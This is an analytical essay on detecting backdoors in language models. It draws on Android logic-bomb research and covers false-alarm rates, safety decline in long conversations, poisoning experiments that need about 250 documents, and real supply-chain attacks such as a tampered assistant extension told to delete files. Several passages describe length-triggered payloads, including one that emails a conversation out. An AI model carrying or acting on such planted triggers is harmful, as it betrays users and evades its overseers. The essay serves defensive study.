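*TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) tried to identify logic bombs in Android apps by how narrow their conditions are. An app that does something only after a fixed date, or only within a small area, is more suspicious than one that does it whenever the user taps a button. The tool analyzes an app's code without running it and looks for conditions on the time, the phone's location or an incoming text message. It keeps the narrow conditions that control a sensitive operation, such as connecting to the internet, and then filters them further.

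The researchers ran the tool on 9,582 apps from Google's app store, which they took to be harmless. They chose apps that use the time, the location or text messages, so this was a harder test than a random selection. The tool finished 9,313 of them within the limit of one hour per app. Some apps appear in more than one column of the table.

| Apps remaining after each step | Time | Location | Text messages |
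|---|---|---|---|
| Analysed | 4,950 | 3,430 | 1,138 |
| Have a condition on this input | 1,026 | 137 | 223 |
| Have a narrow condition on it | 302 | 71 | 89 |
| Narrow condition controls a sensitive operation | 30 | 23 | 64 |
| Left after final filters | 10 | 8 | 17 |

About a fifth of the apps that use the time have code that runs only if a check on the time passes, so an analyst learns very little from finding such a check. After all the steps, the tool flagged 35 apps, or 0.38 percent. Many had obvious innocent reasons, such as an expiry date or a countdown to an event. One app displays "Welcome to Yamagata Station!" when the phone is at that station in Japan. The researchers point out that the same kind of location check could set off a payload when a soldier enters a war zone.

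They counted all 35 as false alarms, although two apps contained something like a backdoor. One of these, MyRemotePhone, replies with the phone's position to any text message that contains "MPS:" and "gps".

The tool also flagged all 14 malicious apps in the test. A contractor wrote 11 of them to imitate state-sponsored malware, so only three samples came from other sources. Even if the 14 were typical, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 81 percent.

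### A replication with far more false alarms

Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, rebuilt TriggerScope from its published description because the original team could not share the tool. Their version, TSOpen, was the weaker of the two tools in the later *TriggerZoo* test. They ran it on 508,122 apps, and it finished analyzing 405,810 and flagged 99,651 of those. About 98 percent of the triggers it reported were time-related.

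The researchers' lowest estimate of TSOpen's false-alarm rate was 17.2 percent. They counted a flagged app as a correct detection if at least one antivirus program classified it as malicious. This is generous, because an app can be malicious without containing a logic bomb.

They also selected 11,338 harmless apps in the same way as the original team. TSOpen flagged 3,099 of them, which they report as 27.3 percent. But TSOpen finished analyzing only 7,297 of these apps, and the original 0.38 percent was a share of finished apps, so the comparable figure is 42 percent.

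The researchers then changed the tool's settings to see what would lower the rate. When they deleted entries at random from its list of 12,755 sensitive operations, they had to remove more than 11,500 to get near the original figure, and the tool then missed 70 to 95 percent of malicious apps. Examining only the code in an app's own package lowered the rate to 0.3 percent, but in some apps this skips more than 93 percent of the code.

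None of this proves the original figures wrong. The list of harmless apps from 2016 no longer exists, so nobody could repeat the test on the same apps. The original team shared three of its 14 malicious apps, and TSOpen found the expected logic bombs in all three. The original team also read the new paper and saw no significant problem with TSOpen's design. Samhi and Bartel think the original tool must have ignored common code libraries, but that can explain only part of the difference, because TSOpen still flagged 1,701 apps after they filtered out libraries.

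The more basic problem is that malicious and harmless apps use the same conditions. One malicious app in the study compares the time with a stored value and, after a set period, sends details of the phone to a remote server. A harmless app, TrackMe, makes a very similar comparison to check whether its free trial has run out. A tool that examines only the condition cannot tell the two apps apart. Such a tool can still save an analyst time. With TSOpen's output, Samhi and Bartel could locate the malicious code in an app in less than two minutes on average.

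### Suspicious is not the same as malicious

*Difuzer* (Samhi, Li and colleagues, 2021) deals with this problem partly by defining its terms more carefully. A hidden sensitive operation is any security-relevant operation that an app performs only under a condition. It is suspicious if it does not fit the app's purpose. Reading the phone's location, for example, fits a navigation app but not a calculator. A suspicious operation is a logic bomb only if it is also malicious. The paper's tool, also called Difuzer, learns what conditions normally look like in harmless apps and flags unusual ones.

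Difuzer flagged 259 of 10,000 malicious apps for code written by the apps' own developers. The researchers examined 102 of these by hand and found a suspicious hidden operation in all but one, but a logic bomb in only 30. The share of false alarms was therefore about 1 percent for suspicious hidden operations and about 70 percent for logic bombs. The researchers' reconstruction of TriggerScope did worse on the same 102 apps, with 35 false alarms out of 37.

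Difuzer also flagged 354 harmless apps, or 3.54 percent. The researchers checked 20 of these and found a suspicious operation in every one. One of the apps existed mainly to show intrusive advertisements. The flagged code in that app was not a logic bomb and did not control the advertising, but investigating the app led Google to remove eight such apps from its store.

The 0.38 percent and the 70 percent measure different things. The first is the share of harmless apps that a tool flags, and the second is the share of a tool's alarms that are wrong. How they are related depends on how common logic bombs are. If a share $b$ of all apps contain one, and the tool flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, then

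$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f(1-b)}$$

Suppose one app in 1,000 contains a logic bomb and the tool finds them all. At the original false-alarm rate of 0.38 percent, about 21 percent of alarms would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 17.2 percent, about 0.6 percent would be real, or one in 170. The same calculation applies to testing language models for length triggers, but the tester doesn't know the base rate $b$ and has reason to expect a high false-alarm rate $f$.

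### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should prevent. OpenAI said this happens because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows.

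OpenAI was describing a weakness it was trying to fix, and nobody has suggested that someone planted it. From outside, though, it looks like a backdoor with a length or turn trigger, because the model behaves well in a short test and gives a harmful answer after enough conversation.

The weakness has since shrunk. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 percent reliable in longer, harder conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported further improvements in long single conversations, of 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and 16 percent for harm to others. It does not give the rates before and after, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem remains.

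*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) measured a similar decline when a simulated user kept pushing for harmful help after the model had refused. The share of safe replies started close to 100 percent, began to fall around depth 3 or 4 of the conversation, and reached about 45 percent by depth 11. Much later, the user's messages became safer, but the model's replies did not recover. This suggests that earlier requests and concessions, which remain in the context, continue to affect the model, although the experiment does not show that they are the only cause.

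The turn-triggered models of Lu and colleagues changed their behaviour at the ninth turn, roughly where ordinary changes with length also appear. A tester who saw only the counts of unsafe replies at turns 1 and 11 could not tell whether a model had a planted trigger or had changed in the ordinary way.

### Accuracy and refusals at long context

Accuracy also falls as inputs get longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models answering questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All 26 did worse at 128,000, with losses ranging from 3.2 percentage points for GLM 4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) found that most models also got worse at looking up stored values as length increased, and that accuracy fell rapidly beyond some tens of thousands of tokens.

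*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on an invented encyclopedia that no model could have seen in training. The models recalled facts almost perfectly up to somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and much less well beyond that. No model invented an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about facts that the text did not contain. But near the limit of what each model could handle, outright refusals to answer rose from zero to between 79 and 90 percent.

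Eliav also measured how well models follow between 10 and 160 rules at once. By 80 rules, no model produced a reply that obeyed all of them. The cause is the number of rules, which is easy to confuse with length because a prompt with more rules is also longer.

Safety behaviour can change in either direction as prompts get longer. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave four models harmful and harmless tasks that required tools, and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from about 5 percent to about 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 percent to about 10 percent according to the abstract, but only to about half the starting rate according to the results section.

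Grok's performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens on both harmful and harmless tasks, and reached zero on the harmless ones at 200,000. It also refused less often, so a tester who measured only refusals might wrongly think that its safety training had switched off.

Some recent models lose much less performance as context grows. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on visual puzzles, with unrelated puzzles as padding. Between about 99,000 and 791,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 lost 2.2 percentage points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.6, and neither loss was statistically significant. The comparison started at 99,000 tokens, so it would not reveal any earlier loss. Still, if models decline less at long context, a planted trigger will be easier to distinguish from ordinary decline.

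### What could distinguish a planted trigger

If a tester treats any loss of accuracy at length as a sign of a backdoor, then $f$ in the formula above is close to 1, because nearly every ordinary model shows some loss. With $d$ also at 1, the share of alarms that are real is about $b$, so the tester learns almost nothing from the test. A useful test has to look for a feature that models with planted triggers have and ordinary models mostly lack.

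An abrupt change in behavior as the input gets longer may suggest a planted trigger, but ordinary models can also change quickly. In the system-prompt test by Wen and colleagues, the backdoor went from rarely active to always active within seven tokens. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found that the performance of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed between 40 and 50 percent of its maximum context length, a range of 12,800 tokens in a window of 128,000. These figures are hard to compare because the planted threshold was only 64 tokens, and nobody has published how abrupt the change would be at a threshold of 60,000. Tests of ordinary models also tend to use widely spaced lengths, which makes it hard to tell how abrupt a change was. Grok's collapse, for example, could have taken 50,000 tokens or 500.

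The software around a model can cause a sharp change in behavior for innocent reasons. If a chat product drops the oldest messages once a conversation passes a fixed limit, the model may lose an important instruction at exactly that length. The cutoff is a conditional branch in ordinary code, like the trial period in TrackMe, and a tester who can read the code can rule it out.

A fixed payload is better evidence. Ordinary decline usually produces a variety of mistakes, while most of the planted backdoors produced a single output, such as the label "World" or a set sentence. Uniformity alone is not enough, because the refusals that Eliav recorded near the context limit were also uniform and nobody had planted them. Whether the behaviour would be useful to somebody matters more. A model that stops answering at 500,000 tokens is probably overloaded, but long input alone is unlikely to make a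 model write commands to email the conversation to an unfamiliar address. That behaviour is the counterpart of the calculator that reads the phone's location.

Ordinary decline with length depends heavily on the content of the text, which may help distinguish it from a planted trigger. In Eliav's tests, changing only the layout of the same facts moved one model's accuracy by as much as 48 points at 128,000 tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding did more damage after the task than before it, and that coherent text did less damage to GPT-4.1-nano than random tokens. A length trigger should activate at the same number of tokens whatever the text contains, so a change that stays at one length across many kinds of text suggests a planted trigger or a limit in the software.

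An ordinary model's behaviour can partly reverse at greater lengths, so a reversal does not clearly separate decline from a band trigger, which should also switch off again. GPT-4.1-nano, for example, refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000.

Comparing a model with related models helps in some cases. Three large Llama models each lost more than 25 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, which suggests a common weakness in how Meta built them. A change at a certain length in only one of several closely related models would be more suspicious. The comparison fails if the related models were trained on the same poisoned data, and many models have no closely related model that a tester can trust.

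All these signs are weakest when the payload imitates ordinary decline. Lu and colleagues trained models to give shorter and worse answers that still addressed the question from the ninth turn onward. A tester who noticed would see a model that gets worse in long conversations, as ordinary models do. A sudden drop at the ninth turn in conversations of very different lengths would be a reason to investigate, but not proof that somebody had planted it.

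Confirming that a trigger was planted would require other evidence, such as poisoned examples in the training data or altered training code. When Difuzer flags a condition in an app, malware analysts can read the code behind it and decide whether it is malicious, as the researchers did for 102 apps, but nobody can yet read a length condition in a model's weights that way.

### No confirmed backdoor in a released model's weights

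The chance that a suspicious change is an attack also depends on how often such attacks happen. Matsuoka sorts the evidence about attacks into four levels. Level A is a controlled demonstration, in which researchers build the attack themselves. Level B is a released system that shows risky behaviour, without evidence that anyone intended it. Level C is a confirmed malicious product or real compromise, and Level D is a hypothesis. The published length and turn triggers are Level A.

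Matsuoka found no publicly confirmed case of a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. The review covers sources up to 5 August 2026, so it excludes any case disclosed later that year.

Several Level C cases are related. In July 2025, an attacker modified an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension, an AI assistant for programmers, so that it instructed the assistant to delete local files and cloud resources. The attack failed only because of a syntax error. A study of 98,380 publicly available skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, confirmed that 157 were malicious. The security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, at least one of which gave an attacker remote access to the computer that loaded it. The access came from ordinary program code in the model's file rather than from learned behavior.

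One of Matsuoka's cases, Shai-Hulud 2.0, contains a logic bomb in the traditional sense. The worm spread through 796 JavaScript packages in November 2025, stealing passwords and keys and copying itself. If it could do neither, it destroyed the files in the user's home directory.

Attackers already use the channels through which models and agents reach their users, but in the confirmed cases they used program code or written instructions rather than backdoors trained into a model. This may be because code is more reliable, and an attacker who can run a program on someone's computer has little need to train a model to misbehave. It may also be because investigators know how to find malicious code but can rarely confirm a learned backdoor.

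No one has counted how many models have been checked for backdoors, so the absence of confirmed cases is less informative than it could be. If investigators had checked 300 models with a method that never misses and found no backdoors, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of models have one.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Lack of opportunity does not explain the absence well. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The trigger was a fixed string, and the payload was meaningless text.

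The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of their training tokens. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

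The result also bears on whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data, which the length-trigger experiments left open. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples largely determined success, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

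The constant number of poisoned documents may not carry over to length triggers. Clean training data almost never contains a secret string, so adding more of it does not contradict a backdoor triggered by one. But adding clean data also adds long texts with ordinary answers, and in the tests by Wen and colleagues, such texts weakened all three kinds of length trigger to some extent. A constant number is therefore more plausible for a length that ordinary training texts rarely reach. Nobody has tested that case, and the poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments averaged only 1,680 tokens.

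Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that a company applies before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers left open whether a more complex payload, such as a harmful action by an agent, needs more poisoned documents.

One person could clearly put 250 documents on the public web. The paper cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. But the documents still have to get through a developer's filters and into the training data, and the attacker cannot check whether they did until the model is released.

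### Why malware's frequency does not carry over

The share of malicious apps that contain a logic bomb can be estimated. Difuzer flagged 259 of 10,000 malicious apps, and if 30 in every 102 flagged apps contain a logic bomb, the total is about 76 apps, or 0.8 percent. The true share is higher, because the tool misses some. This figure shouldn't be applied to language models, because it is a share of apps that antivirus programs had already identified as malicious, and no comparable collection of malicious models exists.

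Logic bombs and model backdoors also require different kinds of access. Anyone who writes a program can add a condition to it, test it the same day and release a new version if it fails. Planting a backdoor in a model's weights requires access to the training data, the training software or the finished file. Tampering with the training of a widely used model is hard to do and hard to verify. Publishing an altered copy of an open-weight model is much easier, but the attacker then has to persuade people to use it. Malware authors also have to persuade people to install things, so this route is closer to what they already do.

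The harm a backdoor can do depends on what the model is allowed to do, so the same backdoored weights could be harmless for one customer and cause serious harm for another. Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold before a backdoored agent can leak a secret: it can read the secret, the trigger condition is met, it has the authority to act, the system lets data out, and someone can receive it. The length-triggered email command in the experiment by Wen and colleagues would do nothing in a chat product that cannot send email. A malicious program on an ordinary computer, by contrast, can usually reach the user's files and the internet without anyone granting it those tools.

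This could make such backdoors less attractive to criminals who want a quick return, and therefore rarer than logic bombs. But the risk also depends on how much each one can affect. A logic bomb in an obscure app affects the people who installed it, while a backdoor in a popular model would reach every product built on it, including agents with access to email, code and payments.
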